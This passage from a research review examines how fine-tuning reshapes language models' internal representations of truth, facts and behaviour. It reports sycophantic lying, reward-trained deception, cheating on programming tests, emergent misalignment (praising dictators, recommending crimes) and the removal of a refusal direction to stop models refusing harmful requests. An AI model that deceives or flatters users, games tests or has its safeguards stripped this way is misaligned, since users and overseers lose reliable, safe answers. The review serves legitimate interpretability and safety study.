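A version of the network with all weights trainable learned in two phases. With 512 subjects and 99% true texts, it memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 batches and predicted them confidently even after a false pair. True and false texts became linearly separable only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network's predictions after false pairs became less confident. This order makes sense because a network can't detect a wrong attribute until it has learned the right one.

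Separation took longer to appear when fewer texts were false, but it appeared even when only one text in a thousand was false. When every text was true, this version never developed separation, apparently because it learned to ignore the first pair. A simpler version, whose attention always covered the first pair, developed separation from true texts alone.

### Evidence from ordinary language models

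Small transformers trained on English sentences also memorised facts before they separated true statements from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each network on only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the result doesn't show that a common direction would emerge across subjects.

They then tested Llama-3-8B on sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct language was about 4.5 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. Adding three times the difference of means to the activations at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences. The model therefore responds to false context as the hypothesis predicts, and the truth direction affects its answers.

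They also followed Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, through pretraining. The probe scores below are AUROC values, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true context above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly (%) | Probe score | Extra entropy of the prediction after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.467 | 0.005 |
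| 3,000 | 24.2 | 0.587 | 0.219 |
| 20,000 | 65.5 | 0.754 | 0.355 |
| 80,000 | 82.2 | 0.799 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5 | 0.831 | 0.518 |

Memorisation and separation overlapped much more in Pythia than in the small network, perhaps because new facts keep appearing in a real model's training data. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that layer normalisation produced the separation in Pythia. They regard their mechanism as one of several possible mechanisms.

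The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, annotators had marked 2.1% of the events whose status was certain as not having happened. Two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels describe what an article reports about an event. In "The minister did not resign", the resignation is labelled as not having happened, though the sentence may be true. The figures therefore show that denials cluster, but not necessarily that false assertions do.

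### What the hypothesis predicts about tuning

In this account, the training distribution directly shapes the representation of truth, so a new distribution could change that representation. The toy calculation extends to pairs of statements that can differ in truth value. If $T$ and $T'$ indicate whether the first and second statements are true, the saving becomes their mutual information, $I(T; T')$, which is zero if $T$ and $T'$ are independent.

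Instruction data probably weaken the link between one false claim and the next. A user may write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a good response corrects the mistake. If all responses were true, a false claim in the request would no longer predict false claims in the response. But the model would still need to recognise the false claim to predict whether the response begins with "Yes" or "No". Tuning should then preserve the truth direction and change how the model uses it, making the model less likely to follow one falsehood with another. Ravfogel and colleagues didn't compare base and tuned models, so this prediction remains untested.

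Training on texts with different pairings could change what the direction separates. In the toy model, the "correct" attribute is the one that usually follows the subject, so enough training on texts that pair France with Lyon would make the network treat Lyon as correct.

### Facts and truth directions before and after tuning

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They studied the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, their developers' fully post-trained versions, and versions that others made from the same base models by instruction tuning alone.

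Du and colleagues first used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where facts affected the answer. They paired statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They patched activations from the true statement into the false one and recorded

$$\log \frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

Repeating this for every layer and token gave a map of where patching mattered. In every model, the important positions were the subject, the object and the last token. For Llama, the correlation between the base model's map and a tuned model's map ranged from 0.979 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements, one of them taken from the instruction data. The correlations for Mistral were similar, except on one set where the instruction-tuned version classified most false statements as true.

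These correlations overstate how similar the maps are, because Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing them. The maps therefore agree automatically wherever patching has little effect. Even so, individual values differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The maps also show where information about a fact passes through the network, which may not be where the weights store it. The broad pattern clearly survived tuning, but the method could miss finer changes.

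Activations patched from the base model into the tuned model almost always worked, but patching in the other direction often failed, so the two models' later layers are not interchangeable. Du and colleagues conclude that tuning keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones. Tuning may instead have slightly changed the form of the activations, with the tuned model's later layers able to use both forms.

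They next used the difference of means to find each truth direction from five sets of statements, then tested it on a sixth. The table gives the accuracy for Llama, where "tuned" means the version that had been through all stages.

| Accuracy (%) on statements about | Base direction in base model | Tuned direction in tuned model | Base direction in tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
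| Spanish words | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animals | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical elements | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Science | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

The base model's direction worked about as well in the tuned model as the tuned model's own direction did. On statements about cities, it worked much better in the tuned model than in the base model. Tuning can therefore change how clearly statements separate along a direction without changing the direction itself, though a shift in the activations relative to the probe's threshold could also produce this improvement.

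The direction also kept its influence on answers. Du and colleagues added or subtracted it to make a model call false statements true and true ones false. They measured how far this shifted the difference between the two answers' probabilities, as a share of the largest possible shift. For statements about cities, the tuned Llama model's own direction scored 0.88 and the base model's direction scored 0.90. The two directions' scores differed by at most 0.04 in all the Llama and Mistral tests.

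### Refusal as a contrast

A method that found similar directions for everything would say little about truth. Du and colleagues therefore applied it to refusal, using the difference between mean activations for harmful and harmless requests. They removed this direction to prevent refusals of harmful requests, or added it to cause refusals of harmless ones. The results for the fully tuned Llama model show a clear change from the base model:

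| Source of the refusal direction | Harmful requests refused after removal (%) | Harmless requests refused after addition (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98 | 0 |
| The same tuned model | 1 | 100 |
| The instruction-tuned version | 36 | 98 |
| The base model | 95 | 8 |

Different developers made the instruction-tuned version and the fully tuned version from the same base model, so the first was not an earlier stage of the second. Even so, their refusal directions were partly interchangeable. Adding the base model's direction to the instruction-tuned version also made it refuse 85% of harmless requests.

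So the method can detect a change in a direction, which makes the stability of the truth direction more convincing. Du and colleagues were less able to explain why tuned models are overconfident, because the neurons known to regulate confidence were largely the same before and after tuning.

### When a lie pleases the user

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that tuning did change the geometry for one kind of falsehood, the sycophantic lie. They asked models science questions, then asked them again with an invented biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. They counted a response as a sycophantic lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's.

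In the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model, probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions or facts about fictional worlds, generally worked on the other kinds but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all kinds together did well on all of them, so there was a general direction that the narrower probes had not found. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist. Steering along the specific directions made the models more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general one made them slightly worse.

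Probes trained on four ordinary kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies, which are told to please a user, with a score of 0.74 in both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base models. The scores were 0.59 and 0.62 in the tuned versions. This is compatible with the results of Du and colleagues, who tested only plain statements, because tuning can preserve the truth direction for statements such as "Paris is in France" and still separate sycophantic lies from other falsehoods.

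However, each model produced its own sycophantic lies, so the base and tuned versions may have lied about different questions, which could affect the comparison. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a truth probe gave reversed results in a model trained through rewards to deceive but not in one only instructed to deceive. This difference disappeared when the comparison matched the models' behaviour.

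A tuned model may also agree with a false claim while retaining information that the claim is false. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 gave in to users about a tenth as often as Llama 3.1, although the circuit behind the behaviour remained.

### Where truth directions stop working

Du and colleagues used short factual statements and looked for a representation of truth at one layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi varied the layer, task and prompt in four tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The figures here are for the tuned Llama-3.1-8B model.

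A probe trained on plain statements about cities classified them almost perfectly from layer 4. Between layers 4 and 10, however, it labelled nearly all true negated statements false and nearly all false ones true, as in the example with Paris and Japan. At layer 7, a direction that reversed under negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, while a general direction that worked for both kinds of statement explained about 10%. The two directions explained equal shares at layer 12, and the general one dominated in later layers. Du and colleagues took their Llama direction from around layer 12, so it may have mixed the two.

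Probes transferred less well to harder tasks. On statements about how many cities in a list were in a particular country, a probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The activations therefore carried some information about whether the longer statements were true, but not along the same direction as for the shorter ones. Scores declined similarly on arithmetic with several operations.

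Even for simple facts, the truth direction depended on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put a question such as "Is the following correct?" before the statement, the truth direction was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions, so the change came mainly from asking for a judgment instead of only presenting a statement.

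An instruction can thus turn the direction a long way without changing any weights, so it is risky to compare base and tuned models on different prompts. Du and colleagues avoided this risk by using the same prompts for both, but their results may therefore not describe a tuned model in a chat.

### Are shared beliefs more stable after tuning?

Dies and colleagues measure belief stability, or how well a judgment holds up alongside a model's other judgments. They tested the 12 tuned models and the corresponding base models, and compared statements that both versions of a model believed. The tuned version had higher average stability in 28 of 36 combinations of model and subject (77.8%). The size of the difference varied, and some base models were more stable than their tuned versions. For example, the base version of the smallest Llama model was substantially more stable on the locations of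 cities.

Part of the difference may come from the measure. A belief survives if its support stays above a threshold, which is the lowest support among all the statements the model believes in that subject, so one weakly held belief is enough to lower the threshold for all the others. For example, if another statement reduces a belief's support to 0.45 in both versions of a model, the belief survives in a tuned version with a threshold of 0.40 but fails in a base version with a threshold of 0.50. The tuned models also receive the statements in a chat template, which base models usually lack.

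Dies and colleagues warn against relying on the absolute scores. A different way of estimating conditional support pushed most scores close to 1, though it ranked the beliefs in a similar order. They describe the effect of tuning as a tendency, which seems right.

### Truth, plausibility or agreement with training text

For plain statements about cities, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between a statement's truth and the log probability that the largest Llama 2 model gave it. When the statements contained "not", the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is a likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" even though it makes the statement false. A direction that separates true from false statements of both kinds therefore can't be measuring probability alone.

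None of the six sets in Du and colleagues' probe tests consisted of negated statements, so a direction that tracks plausibility rather than truth might have passed. Such a direction might also have remained after tuning, since Kauf found that tuning generally preserves the ranking of plausible and implausible sentences. Du and colleagues did include negated statements in their causal tracing, but there they compared where patching worked, not the truth directions.

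Agreement with training text is harder to rule out. These studies mostly use uncontroversial facts, so the true statements are also the ones most texts make. Ravfogel and colleagues define truth in their toy model as the attribute that is frequent in the training data. To separate truth from agreement with training text, researchers would need to test facts that most texts get wrong but that a model could infer from other information. Until then, the safest reading of comparisons between base and tuned models is that tuning largely preserves a distinction between statements that fit what the model learned in pretraining and statements that don't.

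All of these measures also concern whether a statement is true, not its truth conditions. Negation, conjunction and counting are better tests of truth conditions, because they change a sentence's truth value in ways that follow from its meaning. Poulis and colleagues found directions in the later layers of a tuned model that handled "not" and "and" but failed on longer counts. They tested no base models, so finding out whether tuning helps or harms this ability requires other evidence, such as comparisons of how base and tuned models represent negated statements.

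## 2024 to 2026: when fine-tuning changes what a model knows or believes

Most of the tuned models compared so far were trained on general instruction data, which largely agrees with pretraining text. Fine-tuning, the general term for further training on a smaller dataset, can also introduce facts that the pretraining text lacked or contradicted. In some experiments, this changed what a model treated as true. In others, training on a few thousand examples about one subject changed a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects.

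### New facts and wrong answers

Developers have long suspected that training a model to give answers it has no basis for teaches it to make answers up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on a PaLM 2 base model from Google. They sorted factual questions by how well the model could already answer them. They gave the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set they collected its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, as they were for about 36% of the facts.

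They then tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown ones much more slowly. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when its accuracy on separate questions peaked, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones, and the unknown ones had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it could reproduce every training answer but got more test questions wrong. A regression across the training runs gave

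$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts the model had learned, as shares of the dataset. With half of each, a model that has learned only the known facts should score 40.6%, and one that has learned everything 36.4%.

The test questions covered facts that weren't in the fine-tuning data, so the drop in accuracy wasn't just a matter of new answers replacing old ones. Accuracy fell most in a model trained only on unknown facts. On test facts that the base model had always got right, that model's accuracy fell from 95.6% at its best point in training to 55.8% after 50 passes. Training for just as long on well-known facts left accuracy at 98.4%, so length alone doesn't explain the forgetting.

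*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two explanations from earlier work for why fine-tuning on new facts can make a model hallucinate. The tuned model may respond to questions it can't answer by imitating the answers in training examples whose facts were new to it. Learning new facts may also make the words in their answers more probable in unrelated contexts. On either explanation, the old facts could still be in the weights even when the model gives other answers.

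### What ordinary instruction data add

*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of tuning Llama 2 and other base models on open instruction datasets. Full tuning adjusts all the weights, while LoRA freezes them and trains a much smaller set of added weights. After LoRA, the models mostly chose the same tokens as their base models, except near the start of sentences. Full tuning changed token choices throughout.

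LoRA changes a model less than full tuning does, but it gave better answers. GPT-4 rated models tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples as more factual and useful than models fully tuned on 326,000. On medical questions, LoRA tuning on general instructions beat full tuning on 52,000 medical ones. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning, at the scale of open datasets, adds no knowledge or skills, and that full tuning damages those the model already had. The claim about skills looks too strong, because Raghavendra and colleagues' models kept getting better at mathematics with more data.

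Ghosh and colleagues also argue that fully tuned models borrow false details from similar examples in the tuning data. In one model, about 81% of the words that began with a strongly shifted token appeared in that data. This figure is weak evidence by itself, because common words appear in any dataset of that size.

### Topic, style and facts

A model can seem to have forgotten more than it has. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, trained Llama 2 and GPT-2 models on up to a million abstracts of biomedical papers, using the pretraining loss. They also had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts and 1,000 web texts, changing only the topic, the style or the facts. If texts $x_A$ and $x_B$ differ only in style, then averaging over many pairs shows how strongly the model prefers one style:

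$$\log \frac{p(\text{style } A)}{p(\text{style } B)} \approx \text{mean} \log p(x_A) - \text{mean} \log p(x_B)$$

Topic and style accounted for most of the improvement on abstracts and most of the deterioration on web text. The models gave a higher probability to academic prose on biomedical subjects, and so a lower probability to everything else. This shift appeared within the first 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts, was strongest in the first ten tokens of a text, and needed changes to fewer than one weight in a thousand. The preference for true over altered facts changed slowly, and changing it required many more trainable weights.

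The distribution argument describes most of this change well. Loss on web text rose mostly because the models' predictions had shifted away from that kind of text, although the models also gradually lost some of the facts in it.

### Learning a fact without learning to retrieve it

A model may also have learned a fact but be unable to produce it in response to a particular question. Jang, Kim and Lee (October 2026) tested this in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They trained two copies of a 410-million-parameter model on the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. One copy saw only statements such as "The capital of A is B." The other also saw the same facts in four other forms, including questions and short dialogues. They then trained both copies on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements. The table shows how often each copy could complete requests for the new capitals.

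| Request for a new capital | Trained on statements only (%) | Trained on five forms first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9 | 16.5 |

Both copies had learned the new facts equally well by every measure the researchers tried. The first copy still scored zero on the list form after training four times as long on the statements. The second copy did better because of its earlier training on the forms, which helped even when the information in it was false. When that training used just one additional form and paired every country with the wrong capital, accuracy on the list form still reached 64%.

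Jang and colleagues traced the difference to the activations at the last token before the answer. Patching these activations from a statement into a list request raised the first copy's accuracy from 0 to 96.3%, and patching in the other direction lowered it from 99.7% to 2.3%. Activations from a request about a different country worked almost as well, so the activations carried information about how to answer rather than the answer itself.

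Instruction data contain many forms of request, so training on them might make facts easier to retrieve, including facts the model learns later, without adding new ones. But the experiments used invented facts and models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and pretraining will already have exposed larger models to most forms of request. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered 60% of list requests without the extra training.

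### Implanting a false belief

With enough varied text, developers can make a model treat a falsehood much like a true claim. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a belief, meaning that the model uses the claim, defends it and represents it as it does true claims. One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Language models wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where this was true. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web texts and trained an already tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the mixture with the pretraining loss.

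The model then used the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven and when it estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. Across 24 false facts, the model mostly kept such beliefs when it was warned that it had just been trained on something false, and when another model argued with it for four rounds. Stating a false fact in the prompt also changed the model's answers, but the model often dropped the claim when challenged.

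How well fine-tuning implanted a belief depended on what the model had learned in pretraining. It was easy to implant invented events set after the model's training data ended, but not obvious falsehoods. A model trained on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues also applied truth probes, which look for the truth directions described earlier. Probes trained on general knowledge classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The probes did the same for claims made only in a prompt, so this result doesn't show whether the implanted beliefs were firm. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the researchers trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes caught most of the falsehoods,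 but missed all the invented recent events and three of five false versions of earlier events. They may have caught the others by detecting signs that a claim was surprising or hypothetical, rather than signs that the model disbelieved it.

These false facts separate truth from agreement with the training text, and the standard probes generally followed the text.

But a model's beliefs can change without changing what it takes sentences to mean. The cake model's estimate of oven lifespan changed as it should if cakes really baked at 450°F, which suggests that it still interpreted the sentence correctly. In terms of the entailment theorem, the new documents only made one belief more common among writers, without changing entailments.

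### Beliefs on request

Slocum and colleagues' method requires a new training run for every fact. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (November 2026) trained a single 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on documents about many false facts, with a tag before each document stating its fact. They tested the model by putting new false facts in the tag. On simple questions, the model treated these as its own knowledge, without citing the prompt, in 9% of answers before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

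To look for hidden doubt, they translated the model's intermediate activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". The original model produced many of these terms when it read a false fact in the tag, but the trained model produced about as few for false facts as for true ones. Yet the trained model abandoned its beliefs under repeated challenge more often than models trained on a single fact, so a lack of doubt in the activations didn't guarantee a firm belief.

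Training on one false fact also made models worse at telling real things from invented ones in general. Questions about the implanted fact would not reveal this form of forgetting, which the new method mostly avoided.

### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. When asked about other subjects, the tuned model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected and 6% of the time on 48 they had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

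*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. A reward carries far less information than a written response, so they suspected that the training was drawing on something the model already represented.

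They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a few active features from a large learned set. They trained the autoencoder on activations from pretraining text, then compared GPT-4o before and after the harmful tuning. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the tuned versions. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and searched a million web documents for text linked to them. They found recurring stories about villains and domination.

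A calculation shows how such features could let narrow data have broad effects. Suppose a model assumes that each text was written by either a careful writer or a malicious one, and initially gives the malicious writer a probability of 0.1%. If the malicious writer is three times as likely to produce each example of insecure code, ten examples multiply the odds by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, and the probability rises to 98%. The model would then expect malice on every subject. If the code comes from a security course, both writers are equally likely to produce it, and the probability stays at 0.1%. Networks don't literally update this way, but the calculation explains why the effect is broad and why it depends on the framing.

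### Tests of the persona explanation

Nadaf looked for the persona before any harmful tuning. He gave a 14-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model identical responses under two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in activations between the two prompts were similar across four subjects, including medicine and code. Removing this shared component throughout tuning on bad data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random component of the same size made no difference. Adding the shared component to the untuned model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

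These effects are large, but removing the component also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't separate the broad effect from the narrow one. The component came from a model that had already been through instruction tuning, so it may not have formed during pretraining. The security-course comparison also did not replicate in this model, where the educational version produced slightly more misaligned answers (4.5% to 8.0%) than the insecure one (1.8% to 5.2%).

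*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival account. They measured the distance between each test prompt and the harmful training prompts in the model's activations before it was trained on them. Test prompts closer to the training prompts got worse answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A prompt telling the model to play an evil character produced no such pattern. When they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by about half on average. The directions associated with misalignment were similar for bad medical and financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77) but unrelated for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04).

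The correlation comes partly from averaging, because Li and colleagues grouped up to 20 prompts at a time, and they reported the best layer for each model. Their results are still evidence against a single evil persona that takes over on every prompt, and fit better with several features that respond to different prompts. On either view, the spread of the misbehaviour depends on representations the model had before the harmful training.

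### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Misalignment tended to become detectable late in training, after the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average, so stopping early usually avoided it. If the training mainly revealed a malicious writer, one might expect the effect to appear sooner.

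Malicious training content isn't necessary for misalignment either. When Chan and colleagues tuned models on unusual aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of the coherent answers were misaligned, and scatological preferences produced 4.5%. These rates are about the same as others had found with insecure code. Wang and colleagues had reported that about 200 harmless examples could reverse the effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that misalignment vanished almost at once, but traces this largely to a difference in the length of the training responses. When the lengths were matched, the models could go back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour.

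In November 2026, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues tried to put such comparisons on a common basis in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. Tuning on good answers to the same prompts had almost no effect, so the harmful content mattered. But models with the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in quite different ways. Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread to other subjects.

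### A belief that failed to guide later learning

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, combined the two lines of research. Models that learn to cheat on programming tests can become misaligned more broadly, but less so if the prompt during training says that cheating is acceptable. Jose and Stastny tried to implant that view in advance, using about 56,000 synthetic documents. The model passed tests of belief like those of Slocum and colleagues. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained without the documents.

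Models trained on documents linking cheating to particular ethical views adopted those views when they later learned to cheat, as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that this kind of training can add an association more reliably than it can override one. A model can therefore state and defend a belief while an older association determines what it learns from later training.

### What the cases have in common

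| Training | Amount and variety | Relation to earlier learning | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown facts (Gekhman and colleagues) | Questions and answers, up to 50 passes | Absent from it | Slow learning, then more wrong answers about other facts |
| Invented capitals (Jang and colleagues) | 1,000 facts in one form | Nothing to contradict | Retrieval mostly limited to similar wording |
| False facts (Slocum and colleagues) | 40,000 varied documents per fact | From no conflict to flat contradiction | Wide use and firm defence, except of obvious falsehoods |
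| Insecure code (Betley and colleagues) | 6,000 examples of one task | May match a character already learned | Misbehaviour on unrelated subjects in some models |

These experiments used different models and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive. The amount of data doesn't explain the pattern, since four times as much training on statements didn't help with list requests. Variety seems to matter more for new facts, and Slocum and colleagues also found that diverse documents worked better than paraphrases. Training on insecure code is an exception because it had broad effects without variety, which makes sense only if it changed something the model already used across many subjects.

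In every case, tuning only changes the distribution of text, as the distribution argument claims. The false-fact experiments even trained on added documents with the pretraining loss, which is close to training on the corpus Shanahan imagined. The change can still be important, because a model can assign nearly the same probabilities as before to most text and still act on a false belief or give dangerous advice.

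None of these experiments tested entailment. Implanting beliefs probably doesn't change truth conditions, for the reason the cake example suggests. The effect of emergent misalignment is less clear, because the entailment theorems assume that writers say what they believe. If a model has shifted towards the text of deceptive writers, that assumption fails, and its probabilities could become a worse guide to entailment even if it represented the sentences exactly as before.

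## 2023 to 2026: comparing the insides of base and tuned models

Du and colleagues found that truth directions for plain statements largely survive tuning. Other researchers have compared base and tuned models on grammar, repeated words, emotions and sycophancy. Some report that tuning barely changes a model's internals, and others that it reorganises them. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in how they measured change, and each method can mislead in a different way.

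### Matching attention heads

A circuit is a set of network components that together carry out a task. To find one, researchers patch activations one attention head at a time. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, did this for the agreement between subjects and verbs. A clean prompt might ask for the present tense of the Spanish verb "comer" (to eat) after "tú", where the right form is "comes". The corrupted prompt has "yo", which needs "como". The researchers patch one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run and calculate

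$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the log probability of "comes" minus that of "como". If $\Delta$ is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and −2 after patching, the head has a recovery of 0.25. Scoring every head gives a map of where the task happens. A tuned model has the same heads as its base model, so researchers can compare the two maps head by head.

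These scores are noisy, which biases any comparison that starts from the strongest heads. Some of the ten highest scores in a tuned model will be high partly by chance, so the same heads will tend to score lower in the base model even if tuning changed nothing.

### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into features. If one trained on a base model also reconstructs the tuned model's activations well, the two models probably share most of their features. Kissane and colleagues (2024) reported that autoencoders usually transfer from base to chat models. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, found that one autoencoder worked equally well on a small Qwen3 model before tuning, after instruction tuning and after reinforcement learning.

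However, an autoencoder can only use the features it has learned. If tuning added a feature, the autoencoder would miss it or represent it as an odd mixture of old ones, and a small addition would hardly affect the overall reconstruction. Some autoencoders also activate a fixed number of features on every input, so they can't show whether tuning changed how many features a model uses.

Training a second autoencoder on the tuned model doesn't solve the problem. According to earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite, two autoencoders trained on identical data have only about 30% of their features in common. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of features for both models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, describe how it works. The crosscoder reads the activations $a^B$ and $a^T$ of the base and tuned models on the same token, computes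 a single list of feature strengths $f$, and reconstructs each model's activations with a separate set of vectors, $D^B$ and $D^T$. Training minimises

$$\|a^B - \hat a^B\|^2 + \|a^T - \hat a^T\|^2 + \beta \sum_k f_k \big(\|D^B_k\| + \|D^T_k\|\big)$$

where $\hat a$ marks a reconstruction. The last term is a penalty that keeps most features inactive. To see which model a feature belongs to, researchers calculate

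$$\frac{\|D^T_k\|}{\|D^B_k\| + \|D^T_k\|}$$

This value is near 0.5 for a feature the models share, 1 for one found only in the tuned model and 0 for one found only in the base model.

The penalty can make a shared feature look new. Suppose a feature contributes 2 units to the tuned model's activations and 0.4 to the base model's, and $\beta$ is 1. For each model, the crosscoder sets the feature's contribution $c$ to minimise $(s - c)^2 + c$, where $s$ is the true size. The minimum is at $c = s - 0.5$, or at zero if that is negative. The crosscoder therefore gives the feature a size of 1.5 in the tuned model and zero in the base model. The ratio is 1, as if tuning had created the feature, whereas the true sizes would give 0.83. Chen and colleagues note that Minder and colleagues (2025), who used crosscoders to compare Gemma-2-2B with its chat version, had to correct for artefacts of the sparsity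 penalty before they could separate chat-only from base-only features.

### Measuring geometry

Other researchers compare how models arrange their activations. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, gave 12 models short passages, each expressing one of 20 emotions or none. For each model, Jeong averaged the activations in each of these 21 categories, subtracted the overall average, and calculated the cosine between every pair of the resulting vectors. A cosine is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The 210 cosines show, for example, whether "angry" lies closer to "hostile" than to "calm". If two models arrange the emotions alike, their lists of cosines are highly correlated.

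Cosines can be misleading when all of a model's activations have a large component in common, a condition called anisotropy. The activations $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine of 0.98, although the only number that differs between them has opposite signs. Subtracting their average, $(10, 0)$, makes the difference visible unless rounding has already removed it. The 16-bit format Jeong used rounds numbers between 1,024 and 2,048 to the nearest whole number, so it stores 1,500.3 as 1,500.

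This method also can't detect rotation. If tuning turned all the activations in the same way, the cosines between them would not change, though a probe trained on the base model might fail on the tuned one. Comparing the directions themselves avoids this. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, looked for the few directions along which activations vary when a model shows a particular behaviour. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are $r$ such directions before and after training, their overlap is

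$$S = \frac{1}{r}\,\|U^\top V\|^2$$

The overlap is 1 if both sets span the same space and 0 if they are at right angles. Two planes that share one direction and differ by 45° in the other have an overlap of $(1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75$. Estimates from limited data vary even within one model, so an overlap below 1 doesn't prove that training moved anything.

### Circuits that survive tuning

Studies of individual circuits mostly find that tuning reuses what the base model already had. Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking, which is keeping track of facts about several things in a text, such as which object is in which box. According to Chen and colleagues, the study found that fine-tuning improved this ability by strengthening the existing circuit. They also cite Lee and colleagues (2024), who found that DPO made a model less toxic by bypassing the directions responsible for toxicity,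 without removing them.

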